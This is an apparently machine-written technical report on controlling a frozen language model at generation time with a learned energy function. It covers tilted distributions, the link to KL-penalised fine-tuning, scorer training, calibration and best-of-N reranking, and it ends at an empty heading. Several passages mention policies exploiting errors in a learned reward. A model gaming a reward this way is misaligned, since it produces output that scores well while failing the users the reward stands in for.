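# Controlling a frozen language model at generation time with a learned energy function, compared with fine-tuning

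## What an energy function does to a frozen model's outputs

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it.

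The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine these probabilities. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning changes them through further training. A frozen model's weights stay fixed, so changing its output requires changing the prompt or intervening during generation.

One way to intervene is with an energy function, a second, learned model that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number E(x,y), which is lower for text closer to what the builder wants. The property the builder wants is called the attribute, such as positive sentiment, formality, a topic, or the absence of toxicity. Many papers instead use a reward, which is the energy with its sign reversed (r = −E). A simple energy for politeness is minus the natural logarithm of a classifier's estimated probability that a text is polite. The energy is then about 0.1 for a text with a 90%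 probability of being polite and 2.3 for one with a 10% probability.

### The tilted distribution

A politeness score carries little information about grammar, or about whether a reply answers the question. A string of compliments in no particular order might get a very low energy. The usual remedy is to keep the base model's own probabilities in the calculation and let the energy adjust them:

```
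p*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(−β E(x,y)) / Z(x)
```

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the frozen model gives to output y, and p* is the tilted distribution, which the builder wants to sample from. The strength β sets how strongly the energy affects an output's weight. At β = 1, each extra unit of energy divides the weight by about 2.7. Only differences in energy between outputs to the same prompt matter, because Z(x) cancels any constant added to every energy. With the politeness energy above and β = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, so p* is the base model's distribution conditional on the text being polite, as judged by the classifier.

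The partition function Z(x) is the sum of p(y|x)·exp(−βE(x,y)) over every possible output y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for real text. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) combined a fixed language model with a learned energy in this form. The vocabulary had 50,096 tokens and the outputs were 40 tokens long, giving about 10^188 possible texts. A machine that scored a trillion of them a second would need more than 10^168 years to score them all. The base model avoids this problem because it normalises one token at a time, over 50,096 entries.

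A program can still use the formula without computing Z exactly. Z cancels in the ratio of two outputs' tilted probabilities, so the program can compare candidates without knowing it. Z is also the average of exp(−βE) over outputs drawn from the base model, so the program can estimate it from a batch of samples.

To see what the tilt does, suppose a model has four possible replies to a customer's complaint, A to D, with base probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and energies 2, 1, 0 and −0.5. At β = 1 the weights before normalising are 0.50·e^(−2) = 0.068, 0.30·e^(−1) = 0.110, 0.15·1 = 0.150 and 0.05·e^(0.5) = 0.082. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 0.410, gives the β = 1 column below. The last row uses the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far a distribution has moved from the base model.

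| Reply | Energy | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.500 | 0.165 | 0.027 | under 0.001 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.269 | 0.121 | 0.003 |
| C | 0 | 0.150 | 0.365 | 0.447 | 0.197 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.050 | 0.201 | 0.405 | 0.800 |
| Average energy | | 1.275 | 0.498 | −0.027 | −0.397 |
| KL from the base model | | 0 | 0.392 | 1.145 | 2.260 |

A rule that takes the lowest-energy reply always picks D. The tilted distribution at β = 1 favours C, which has nearly as low an energy and is three times as probable under the base model. D becomes more probable than C only when β exceeds 2.2. At β = 0 the energy has no effect, and the distribution is the same as the base model's. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the lowest-energy reply. If several replies tie for lowest, they split it in proportion to their base-model probabilities.

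The tilt also only multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an output with zero probability stays at zero however low its energy. An output with a probability of one in a billion is out of reach in practice for a system that draws a hundred samples. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats this dependence on the frozen model for good candidates as the basic limit on sampling-based methods.

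### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same target

The exponential form may look arbitrary. It is in fact the exact answer to a natural question: which distribution q over outputs gets the highest average reward, if moving away from the base model has a price? Set that price at 1/β per nat of KL divergence, and the quantity to maximise is

```
J(q) = average of r under q − (1/β) · KL(q‖p)
```

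The divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of log(q/p). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Now measure the divergence of q from the tilted distribution, substituting the formula for p* and writing −r for E:

```
KL(q‖p*) = average under q of [ log(q/p) − β r + log Z ]
         = KL(q‖p) − β · (average of r under q) + log Z
         = log Z − β · J(q)
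```

Rearranging gives J(q) = (log Z − KL(q‖p*))/β. Z does not depend on q, so J is largest when KL(q‖p*) is zero, which happens only when q = p*. For the four replies at β = 1, the tilted distribution p* scores −0.498 − 0.392 = −0.890, which equals log Z. The alternatives score lower: −1.275 for the untouched base model, −1.897 for always answering C, and −2.496 for always answering D, where the 0.5 gain in reward is outweighed by a KL penalty of 3.0 nats.

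*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the result to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975. For fine-tuning, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues proved the link to the divergence from p* in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, and Dymetman (2026) proves it in a few lines in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Both papers use β for the weight on the divergence penalty, so their β is the reciprocal of the one here, and a larger value changes the model's outputs less. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same convention as this report in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, where their Energy-Based Decoding method revises a frozen model's drafts. Anyone copying a β value from a paper has to check which convention it uses.

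J is also the standard objective for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. The model generates outputs, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. Fine-tuning this way and steering a frozen model therefore have the same target distribution if they use the same score and the same β.

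*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the KL penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward text. That would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A learned reward also has errors, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that unpenalised training can settle on narrow outputs that exploit them. Dymetman notes that some recent work on training models for long chains of reasoning drops the penalty as too conservative. For a model trained that way, the equivalence with the tilt no longer holds.

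### Where the two routes part

Fine-tuning tries to build p* into the weights, so that the model's ordinary next-token probabilities produce it. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe this as amortisation, because the search is done once, in training, and afterwards a single sample may be enough. A system with a frozen model needs extra samples, extra scoring or both for every output. But it leaves the base model intact and keeps the energy function separate, so a developer can change β from one request to the next or swap in a different energy function. Fine-tuning for a new attribute means training the large model again, which *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) counts among the main drawbacks of fine-tuning. The tilt needs only samples from the base model, so it also works when the model's owner sells access to its text and keeps the weights private.

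The two approaches also have different approximation errors. Choosing among candidates sampled from a frozen model introduces error because the sample is small, and for some procedures this error shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates grows. Fine-tuning can leave a permanent error, either because no setting of the weights produces p* or because the optimiser does not find one that does.

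Dymetman built a toy case small enough to compute exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens, the outputs are three tokens long, and a pass/fail scorer accepts the 9 of the 27 sequences whose first and last tokens match. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The model being trained conditions only on the previous token, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. When Dymetman raised the strength to 5 (in the convention used here), training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At 10, one sequence held 97%. The ideal distribution, which is the base model restricted to passing outputs, gives nearly half its probability to the six passing sequences that do not repeat a single token, which training had nearly eliminated. Some models with the same one-token context come much closer to that ideal, but the training objective does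 not select them.

On the same problem, a frozen base model with a filter that discards failures reproduces the ideal distribution exactly, using about three draws for every output kept. The comparison favors the filter, because Dymetman restricted the trained model so that it could not succeed, while real language models see the whole preceding text. But when he removed the restriction, which made the right answer possible for the model, gradient descent still collapsed at high strength. The toy problem shows how the failure can happen, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens in large models and how much it reduces diversity.

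Korbak and colleagues conclude from their Bayesian reading that bad output from such a system can have two separate causes. Either the target is wrong, because the energy does not capture the attribute, or the target is right but the procedure fails to reach it. More samples or longer training can help only in the second case. If the energy is wrong, approximating the target more closely may well make the text worse.

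### Supervised fine-tuning has a different target

Supervised fine-tuning, the other common alternative, uses no score. The developer collects examples of good outputs and trains the model to give them higher probability, token by token. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as minimising the KL divergence from the dataset's distribution of responses to the model's. The target is the dataset's distribution, so if the examples are polite and also short, the model is trained towards short responses as well as polite ones. The base model supplies the starting weights but is not part of the target, and there is no β to set.

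The direction of the divergence matters when the model cannot match its target exactly. According to Dai and Du, supervised training tends to spread probability over everything in the examples and may give some to bad outputs too. In their account, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses the opposite direction, which keeps bad outputs rare but may drop some good ones.

Supervised training can also target the tilted distribution. A developer can sample from the base model, discard whatever a pass/fail scorer rejects, and train on the rest. Dai and Du show that the accepted samples follow the distribution that the tilt approaches as its strength increases without limit. Whether supervised fine-tuning has a different target from the tilt therefore depends on where its examples come from. Human-written examples usually define a different target.

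### What a builder has to decide

The formula does not specify the energy function, and most of the difficulty is in finding a good one. The function has to be accurate on the texts that the tilt makes common, which may be quite unlike its training texts. In the four-reply example, raising β from 1 to 5 increases reply D's share of the outputs from one fifth to four fifths. If D's energy of −0.5 was a mistake, users now see a wrongly scored reply most of the time.

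The energy score can be applied at different points in generation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) separates methods that sample several complete responses and keep the best from methods that adjust the probability of each next token. Other methods score unfinished text and extend only the promising branches, or repeatedly revise a complete draft. Scoring complete responses is straightforward because E(x,y) is defined on them, but the system must first generate every one. Acting earlier can save computation. However, it requires predictions about text not yet written, because the correct odds for the next token depend on the average of exp(−βE) over all the ways the base model might finish.

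Then there is β, which has no meaning on its own. Doubling every energy has the same effect as doubling β, so a value that works with one energy function says little about another. Even with the scale fixed, the right value depends on the base model. Dymetman works this out for a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0. If the base model passes a fraction a of the time and the builder wants a fraction μ, the strength must be

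```
β = log( μ / (1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − a) / a )
```

Getting 90% of outputs to pass takes β = 4.4 if the base model passes 10% of the time, 2.2 if it passes half the time, and 0 if it already passes 90% of the time. The output distribution moves 1.76 nats from the base model's in the first case and 0.37 in the second. Dymetman advises choosing a target pass rate, estimating the base model's pass rate, a, from a batch of its samples, and calculating β from the two. This works as long as outputs that pass the scorer have the property the builder wants, which depends on how the scorer was trained.

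## Training the energy function

Most energy functions are pretrained language models with a new last layer that outputs a single number for the whole text instead of next-token probabilities. The training examples and the loss determine what that number measures. A builder can train on human-written text, attribute labels or pairwise preferences, or fit weights to a handful of measurable text statistics.

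### Telling human text from generated text

Noise-contrastive estimation fits a probability distribution by training a classifier to distinguish texts drawn from the target distribution from "noise" texts drawn from a known distribution. If the training set has equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text y came from the target distribution as m(y)/(m(y) + n(y)), where m(y) is the model's probability for y and n(y) is the noise distribution's.

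Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, works through the case where the model is a frozen language model p with an energy attached, and the noise comes from p itself. Leaving out the prompt and Z, and setting β = 1:

```
P(real | y) = p(y)·exp(−E(y)) / ( p(y)·exp(−E(y)) + p(y) )
            = 1 / (1 + exp(E(y)))
```

The base model's probability p(y) is a factor of every term, so it cancels. What remains is the usual loss for a two-class classifier, with human texts y⁺ and texts y⁻ from the frozen model:

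```
L = − average of log[ 1 / (1 + exp(E(y⁺))) ]
    − average of log[ 1 / (1 + exp(−E(y⁻))) ]
```

Training lowers the energy of human text and raises the energy of generated text, and it never has to compute p(y) or Z.

Deng and colleagues used this loss. They showed that if data is unlimited, the scorer is flexible enough, and the base model can produce every text that people write, the loss reaches its minimum when p(y)·exp(−E(y)) equals p_human(y), the distribution of human text. At that point, E(y) = log p(y) − log p_human(y). A text three times as common in human writing as in the model's output gets an energy of −1.1, and one a third as common gets +1.1. The weights p(y)·exp(−E(y)) then add up to one, so Z = 1, and β = 1 is the right strength. Training doesn't reach this optimum in practice, so they still had to estimate Z to measure their results.

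With many prompts, the energy has to account for a separate constant Z(x) for each one. Dai and Du describe a ranking version that avoids this. The scorer gets one human text y₀ and K generated texts, and the loss is the negative log of the ratio of exp(−E(y₀)) to the sum of exp(−E) over all K + 1 texts. A constant added to every energy for the same prompt cancels, so the ranking loss gives no estimate of Z(x).

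Both versions need noise that resembles the real texts. Dai and Du warn that if the two are easy to tell apart, the classifier succeeds without learning much about the data. Random strings of words would therefore be useless as noise. The frozen model's own samples are fluent and easy to generate, and they are the texts that the finished system will score.

### The 2020 experiments

Deng and colleagues' main base model was a 12-layer network with 203 million parameters, trained on CC-News, a collection of about 16 billion words of English news. They gave it 120 tokens of a real article and had it write the next 40. For each article opening, they used 16 stored continuations as the generated class and the real continuation as the human class.

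To produce an output, the system drew 10,000 continuations, scored them all, and picked one at random with probability proportional to exp(−E). This approximates the tilted distribution at β = 1, but it would not be exact even with unlimited draws, because the base model sampled each token from only its ten most probable.

The table gives perplexity on held-out news. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of 333 article openings for which more human raters preferred the system's continuation than preferred the base model's.

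| System | Perplexity | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (203M parameters) | 17.57 | |
| Larger language model (408M), no energy | 15.74 | 46.8% (p = 0.88) |
| Base + left-to-right energy (203M) | 15.57–15.58 | 52.9% (p = 0.16) |
| Base + bidirectional energy (125M) | 14.61–14.64 | 56.3% (p = 0.015) |
| Base + large bidirectional energy (355M) | 13.97–14.00 | 58.9% (p = 0.0008) |

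The perplexities of the combined systems are given as ranges because they depend on Z, which the team bounded from 100,000 samples. The estimates closely matched the exact values at the last token of the continuation, where a program can add up every possibility.

Doubling the size of the language model cut perplexity by almost two points, but raters still preferred the two bidirectional energy-based systems to the larger model, on 57.9% and 59.9% of openings. Their preference is therefore unlikely to come from extra parameters alone. The energy function also improved a stronger, 24-layer base model, with the large bidirectional version lowering perplexity from 14.89 to between 12.10 and 12.16. Raters still preferred the human continuation to that system's on 55% of openings.

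A preference of 56–60% is a modest gain for 10,000 samples per output, and its size may not carry over to current models, which are far larger. There is some evidence that the improvement was not specific to the scorer used to choose the outputs. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) tested the outputs with a separate detector trained on three text collections. The detector classified 17.8% of the base model's texts as human, compared with 31.8% of the combined system's.

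Deng and colleagues say that the scorer mostly models the flaws of generated text. The loss treats real and generated text symmetrically, so a scorer can do well by modelling either one, and generated text has the simpler structure. In their account, resampling therefore mainly gives less weight to the base model's worst samples. Bakhtin and colleagues found that most of the samples with the highest energies contained repetition. If the base model is weak, its flaws are so obvious that the scorer learns little, and its samples contain almost no good text to choose from.

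### Attribute classifiers

For a named attribute, the direct route is the one in the politeness example: train a classifier on texts with and without the attribute, and set E(y) = −log p(attribute | y). Dai and Du show that the same energy comes from two language models, one of text in general and one of text with the attribute. Up to a constant, it is

```
E(y) = log p_general(y) − log p_attribute(y)
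```

A developer who has polite text but no impolite examples can still build an energy function for politeness by training a second language model on the polite text and taking the difference between its log-probability and the frozen model's.

Because the energy is the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability, raising the probability that a text is polite from 99% to 99.9% lowers the energy by only 0.009, so exaggerated politeness gains almost nothing. If the score were the classifier's raw log-odds instead, the same change would raise it by 2.3, and the tilt would keep pushing towards gushing text long after every reply was polite enough.

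Ready-made classifiers may be less accurate on text that differs from their training data. The 2025 paper *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* used a public sentiment classifier built for Twitter posts to stand in for human preferences on film reviews. This is reasonable in a controlled experiment, where the classifier's output is treated as correct by definition. In a product, the same choice would carry over the classifier's mistakes on long reviews, sarcasm and plot summaries of sad films.

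### Preference pairs

Some attributes are hard to label but easy to compare. People may disagree on whether a reply is helpful and still agree on which of two replies is more so. A reward model learns from such pairs, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the probability of preferring y⁺ to y⁻ depend on the difference in their rewards:

```
P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp( −[ r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ] ))

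loss = − average of log P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x)
```

A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator picks y⁺, and a gap of 2 means 88%. With r = −E, this probability has the same formula as the ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation with a single generated text, but the training data differ. Noise-contrastive estimation takes y⁺ from the target distribution and y⁻ from the base model, while a reward model may be trained on two texts from a language model, with y⁺ being the one the annotator prefers.

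The scale of a Bradley–Terry reward reflects how consistently annotators choose one text over another, which has no fixed relation to how much more often the system should produce the preferred one. So there is no particular reason to set β = 1 when a builder bases the energy on a reward model's raw score, as Wang and colleagues do for complete responses.

Preference labels also contain mistakes, which a reward model can learn. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, tried to correct a trained reward model without retraining it. They add a small network, about 3% of the reward model's size, that takes the model's internal representation of a text and a possible score and estimates how well the two fit. Its energy is defined over scores, unlike the energy in the tilt, which is defined over texts. They train the network by noise-contrastive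 estimation to distinguish the original score, with slight noise added, from 768 alternatives sampled around it. When the reward model is used, up to 50 gradient steps move the score to the best-fitting value.

The main test used a very small reward model, with 44 million parameters. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two public benchmarks, RMB and RewardBench. Random guessing would score 50% in every row except the two marked best-of-N, where the model must pick the best of several responses.

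| Test | Original | Average of three reward models | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB harmlessness, pairs | 52.1 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| RMB harmlessness, best-of-N | 36.8 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| RMB helpfulness, pairs | 48.6 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| RMB helpfulness, best-of-N | 33.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| RewardBench chat | 81.0 | 83.0 | 78.2 |
| RewardBench hard chat | 31.0 | 31.7 | 35.5 |
| RewardBench safety | 40.9 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
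| RewardBench reasoning | 67.5 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

The refinement improves results on nearly every test and takes less scoring time than running three reward models. But the original scorer is close to chance on several tests and worse than chance on two, and the refinement does not fix those two. The training data may be one reason. Lochab and Zhang discard the pairs that the original scorer ranks wrongly, about a quarter of the total, so the small network never trains on the clearest examples of the errors it should correct. When they used the refined score for reinforcement learning, the model still exploited the reward, but began later.

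### Weights on measurable statistics

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, build an energy from statistics f₁ to f_K that a program can compute on any text, such as the share of repeated phrases. They look for the distribution q that is closest to the base model, measured by KL(q‖p), among those whose average for every statistic equals the average in human text. The solution is again a tilted distribution, with energy

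```
E(y) = μ₁ f₁(y) + μ₂ f₂(y) + … + μ_K f_K(y)
```

Only the weights μ are unknown. To find them, the program draws one batch of texts from the frozen model, weights each text by exp(−E), and computes the weighted average of every statistic. It then adjusts μ to shrink the relative gaps between these averages and the human ones, and repeats the weighting, averaging, and adjustment until the gaps are small. This happens once, on a small development set, before the system is used. Dymetman's formula for β in the previous section is the simplest case, with a single pass/fail statistic and a target pass rate in place of a human average.

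Matching the averages also improves the model's fit to human text as a whole. Write H(h,q) for the average of −log q over human texts, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Since log q = log p − E − log Z,

```
H(h,q)  = H(h,p) + (average E on human text) + log Z
KL(q‖p) = − (average E under q) − log Z
```

The constraints make the two averages of E equal, so adding the lines gives H(h,q) = H(h,p) − KL(q‖p). The divergence is never negative, so perplexity on human text cannot rise. This derivation requires the averages to be exactly equal, but with fitted weights they are only approximately equal.

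Ji and colleagues used nine statistics covering repetition, similarity in meaning between the prompt and the continuation, lexical diversity, and how surprising the text is to a language model. They resampled from 25 candidates per prompt. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text, their outputs scored 62.5 for coherence, 92.2 for diversity and 22.8 for surprise, compared with 62.3, 92.5 and 23.2 for human writing. Nucleus sampling, a standard method that drops the least likely tokens at each step, scored 57.3, 92.4 and 17.3.

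Close agreement is expected when the same statistics are used as both the target and the test, so human ratings and perplexity are better evidence. Raters judged the outputs more coherent than those of nucleus sampling in 66% of comparisons and less coherent in 15%. Perplexity fell from 23.1 to 22.0 for GPT-2 XL, but only from 16.4 to 16.2 for the larger OPT-6.7B.

The method controls little beyond the listed statistics. Leaving out the phrase-repetition statistics raised the rate of repeated four-token phrases from 0.42% to 3.57%, compared with 0.48% in human text. Matching an average also constrains some attributes only weakly. An average politeness score of 0.8 could mean that every reply is fairly polite or that one in five is rude.

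### Which texts to train on

A scorer for a frozen model only ranks that model's outputs, and it is an easy mistake to train it on other text. If the polite examples come from human customer-service agents and the impolite ones from the base model, for instance, a classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting whether a human or the model wrote the text. This doesn't help it rank candidates that all come from the model, and may make the ranking worse.

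*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a case of this with image captions. A scorer trained to prefer reference captions to the model's own captions learned to recognise human authorship. On a benchmark where a model had written both responses, the scorer tended to prefer the wrong one. Deng and colleagues deliberately trained on human-versus-model text because they wanted human-likeness. For any other attribute, it is safer to label samples from the base model, so that both classes come from the same source.

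Scorers also transfer poorly between kinds of text. A detector that Bakhtin and colleagues trained on news was right 88.4% of the time on news, but only 65.5% on Wikipedia and 60.6% on fiction. Training on all three raised accuracy to 80.9% on Wikipedia and 90.4% on fiction, and left it almost unchanged on news, at 88.5%.

Changing the base model or its sampling settings can reduce accuracy just as much. The same team took a detector trained on their own model's output and applied it to the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The detector was right 79% of the time when GPT-2 chose among its most probable tokens, and 61% when it sampled from the full distribution. After further training on GPT-2's output, accuracy rose to 95% and 99%, respectively. Anyone who upgrades the frozen model will probably need to collect new samples and retrain the scorer.

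### Size and direction

Larger scorers are better at telling human text from generated text, though the gains shrink. On news, Bakhtin and colleagues got 58.6% accuracy from a scorer that sums one number per token and ignores order, 77.6% from a small recurrent network, and 88.4% from a transformer about the size of the model that wrote the text. Using the language model's own probability as the score gave 50.8%, barely better than chance, so the learned energy captured information that the base model's probabilities lacked.

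The builder must also choose between a left-to-right scorer, which processes each token using only the ones before it, and a bidirectional scorer, which uses the whole text at every position. Deng and colleagues compared the two at 203 million parameters each, on the 24-layer base model. Perplexity was about 13.8 with the left-to-right scorer and 12.4 with the bidirectional one. They suspect that left-to-right scorers share some weaknesses with the left-to-right models they score. The bidirectional scorer is the better default for complete texts. A left-to-right scorer is better suited to unfinished text, but scoring unfinished text requires separate training.

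### Combining several energies

When a reply must be polite, formal and on topic at once, each requirement can have its own energy, and the energies can be added. Adding them multiplies the corresponding weights, so only texts that score well on every requirement keep much probability. Ou describes Mix-and-Match, a 2022 system that builds its energy from separate expert scorers in this way. Dai and Du show that if each term is a classifier energy, −log p(attribute | y), and the attributes are independent given the text, the tilt at β = 1 gives the base model's distribution conditional on all the attributes. The independence holds whenever the text alone determines whether it has each attribute.

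The energy terms being added must be classifier energies. The base model already accounts for the general probability of the text, and adding the energies of two complete language models, one of polite text and one of formal text, would count that probability two more times.

For "polite or formal", Dai and Du combine the energies with a soft minimum, −log(exp(−E₁) + exp(−E₂)), which is low when either energy is low. An arbitrary constant in one of the energies is harmless in a sum, but it shifts the balance between the two attributes in a soft minimum. For "not polite", they subtract the politeness energy. With a classifier, −log(1 − p(polite | y)) is safer because it levels off once the text is clearly not polite, while the subtracted energy keeps falling as p(polite | y) approaches zero and so favors ever ruder text.

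Energies from separate training runs have no common scale, so each needs a weight when they are added together. If reward-model scores vary by 20 units between candidates and a toxicity energy varies by 3, the reward model will almost entirely determine the result of an unweighted sum. Builders can tune the weights by hand or use the fitting procedure from Ji and colleagues, which works for any function of the text. With that procedure, they set a target average for each scorer and solve for the weights, as long as some reweighting of the base model's samples can meet all the targets at once.

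Adding terms also requires each scorer to generalize further, because texts that satisfy three requirements may be rare in the training data for any one of them. A politeness classifier trained on chat may have had no formal legal refusals in its training data, yet the combined terms could make such refusals common in the output.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among the texts it rates 80% likely to be polite, about 80% are polite. Calibration matters when the system samples from the tilted distribution or adds energies together, but not when it always takes the single lowest-energy candidate, because that choice depends only on how the candidates rank.

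An overconfident classifier that doubles the true log-odds exaggerates energy differences between texts with low probabilities and shrinks them between texts with high probabilities, so no single value of β can correct both errors. Two texts with true probabilities of 10% and 30% should differ by 1.1 units of energy, but this classifier puts them 2.5 apart. Two texts at 70% and 90% should differ by 0.25, but it puts them 0.16 apart.

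The standard way to calibrate raw scores is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled data so that 1/(1 + exp(−(a·s + b))) matches the observed frequencies for a raw score s. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on conversations between people and chatbots, applies this to the score gap between two responses. It fits a and b on half of a benchmark, and on the other half its stated confidence differs from its actual accuracy by 2.76% on average. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) first averages a judge model's answers over different orderings of the options to remove position bias, then fits two parameters on a small labelled set. A calibration fitted on benchmark text may not hold for a particular base model, so the labelled set should come from that model's samples.

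### Checking a scorer before use

The most informative test of the energy function is its ranking accuracy on the frozen model's own outputs. The builder samples several outputs per prompt with the planned sampling settings, has people compare pairs from the same prompt, and counts how often the energy function assigns lower energy to the preferred text. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Accuracy should also rise with the energy gap between the two outputs. If it does not, the size of the energy is uninformative and resampling by exp(−βE) makes little sense.

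A scorer's average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of pairs. Lochab and Zhang's original reward model was right on 81% of ordinary chat pairs but 31% of hard ones, which is worse than chance. Breaking the results down by topic, length and difficulty shows whether a scorer has learned the attribute or something that usually accompanies it. Testing on pairs matched for length is an easy way to detect a scorer that prefers long replies.

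An energy function that scores whole texts can fail badly on text unlike anything the base model writes, so this needs a separate test. Bakhtin and colleagues found that their energy function gave random text lower energy than real text. Replacing words or swapping neighbouring ones also lowered the energy on average, and changing a few names could flip its sign. They argue that this is tolerable because the base model gives such text a very low probability, and the tilt multiplies that probability by exp(−βE). This argument holds for a system that only chooses among the model's own samples. It is weaker when β is high, or when a method edits drafts directly and can produce text the model would never write. To check for the problem, the builder can corrupt some good outputs and see whether log p(y|x) − βE(x,y) falls at the β planned for use.

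The builder should also label the texts the scorer rates highest, because users will mostly see these, and a random set of test pairs contains hardly any of them.

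## Scoring every candidate in a pool of complete outputs

Exhaustive reranking usually means collecting a fixed pool of complete outputs for one prompt, scoring every one, and choosing among them. The pool is needed because the 10^188 possible forty-token outputs counted earlier are too many for any program to score. It may hold four candidates or ten thousand. A program can also pack a very large pool into a lattice, a graph in which candidates share the words they have in common, and search all the paths through it.

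### Choosing one output from the pool

The system draws N outputs from the frozen model, independently and with the same sampling settings, and computes the energy of each. Best-of-N returns the output with the lowest energy. Resampling picks one at random instead, and gives candidate i the probability

```
exp(−β E_i) / [ exp(−β E_1) + … + exp(−β E_N) ]
```

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues call this Soft Best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the procedure approaches best-of-N. The formula omits the base model's probability p(y) because an output that is twice as probable already turns up twice as often in the sample. For a fixed β, the result approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. Deng and colleagues used this procedure with their 10,000 continuations.

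The required pool size N depends on how unequal the weights w = exp(−βE) are. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), which equals N when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when one candidate dominates. For the four replies to a complaint in the first section, a pool of 16 has an effective sample size of about 8 at β = 1 and about 1.2 at β = 5, where the procedure is nearly the same as best-of-N.

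Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution takes more computation. Rejection sampling accepts each draw with a probability proportional to exp(−βE) and repeats until it accepts one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the number of draws can grow as exp(βR), where R is the range of the reward. With R = 1, that is about 150 draws at β = 5 and 22,000 at β = 10.

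Best-of-N has a simple formula when each single output is rare and no two tie. Let u(y) be the share of the base model's outputs that have higher energy than y. For the system to return y, one of the N draws must be y and the other N − 1 must all score worse, so the probability is

```
N · p(y) · u(y)^(N−1)  =  N · p(y) · exp( −(N−1) · [ −ln u(y) ] )
```

This is a tilted distribution too, with −ln u(y) as the energy and N − 1 as the strength. Best-of-N tilts by an output's rank, so the scale and calibration of the energy make no difference. It also cannot make any output more than N times as probable as it was. Averaging the logarithm of N·u^(N−1) over the returned outputs gives the KL divergence from the base model:

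```
KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N
```

The formula gives 0.64 nats at N = 4 and 1.84 at N = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, often treated as exact, is an upper bound. The gap appears in the example of the four replies because, with so few possible outputs, the pool often contains repeats.

| Reply | Energy | Base model | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
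|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.500 | 0.063 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.347 | 0.028 | under 0.001 |
| C | 0 | 0.150 | 0.405 | 0.412 | 0.038 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.050 | 0.185 | 0.560 | 0.962 |
| Average energy | | 1.275 | 0.379 | −0.252 | −0.481 |
| KL from the base model | | 0 | 0.566 | 1.702 | 2.795 |
| Upper bound on KL | | 0 | 0.636 | 1.835 | 3.175 |

The tilt at β = 1.2 has a slightly lower average energy (0.360) and a slightly lower divergence (0.544 nats) than best-of-4. No distribution can beat the tilt on this trade-off, so best-of-4 is close to optimal.

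Khalaf and colleagues get closer to the tilt by randomising the pool size. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. If the reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an output with reward u becomes (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)) times as probable as under the base model. The exponential factor is a tilt of strength μ, and the other factor changes slowly with u. At the same average reward, Best-of-Poisson moved at most 0.007 nats further from the base model than the exact tilt did.

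Khalaf and colleagues regard the assumption that scores are uniformly distributed as mild, because a program can replace any score with its percentile. This replacement doesn't affect which candidate best-of-N selects, but it changes the tilt. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates a tilt by percentile. A builder who has calibrated an energy so that β = 1 gives the conditional distribution still needs resampling.

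### Rare attributes and imperfect scorers

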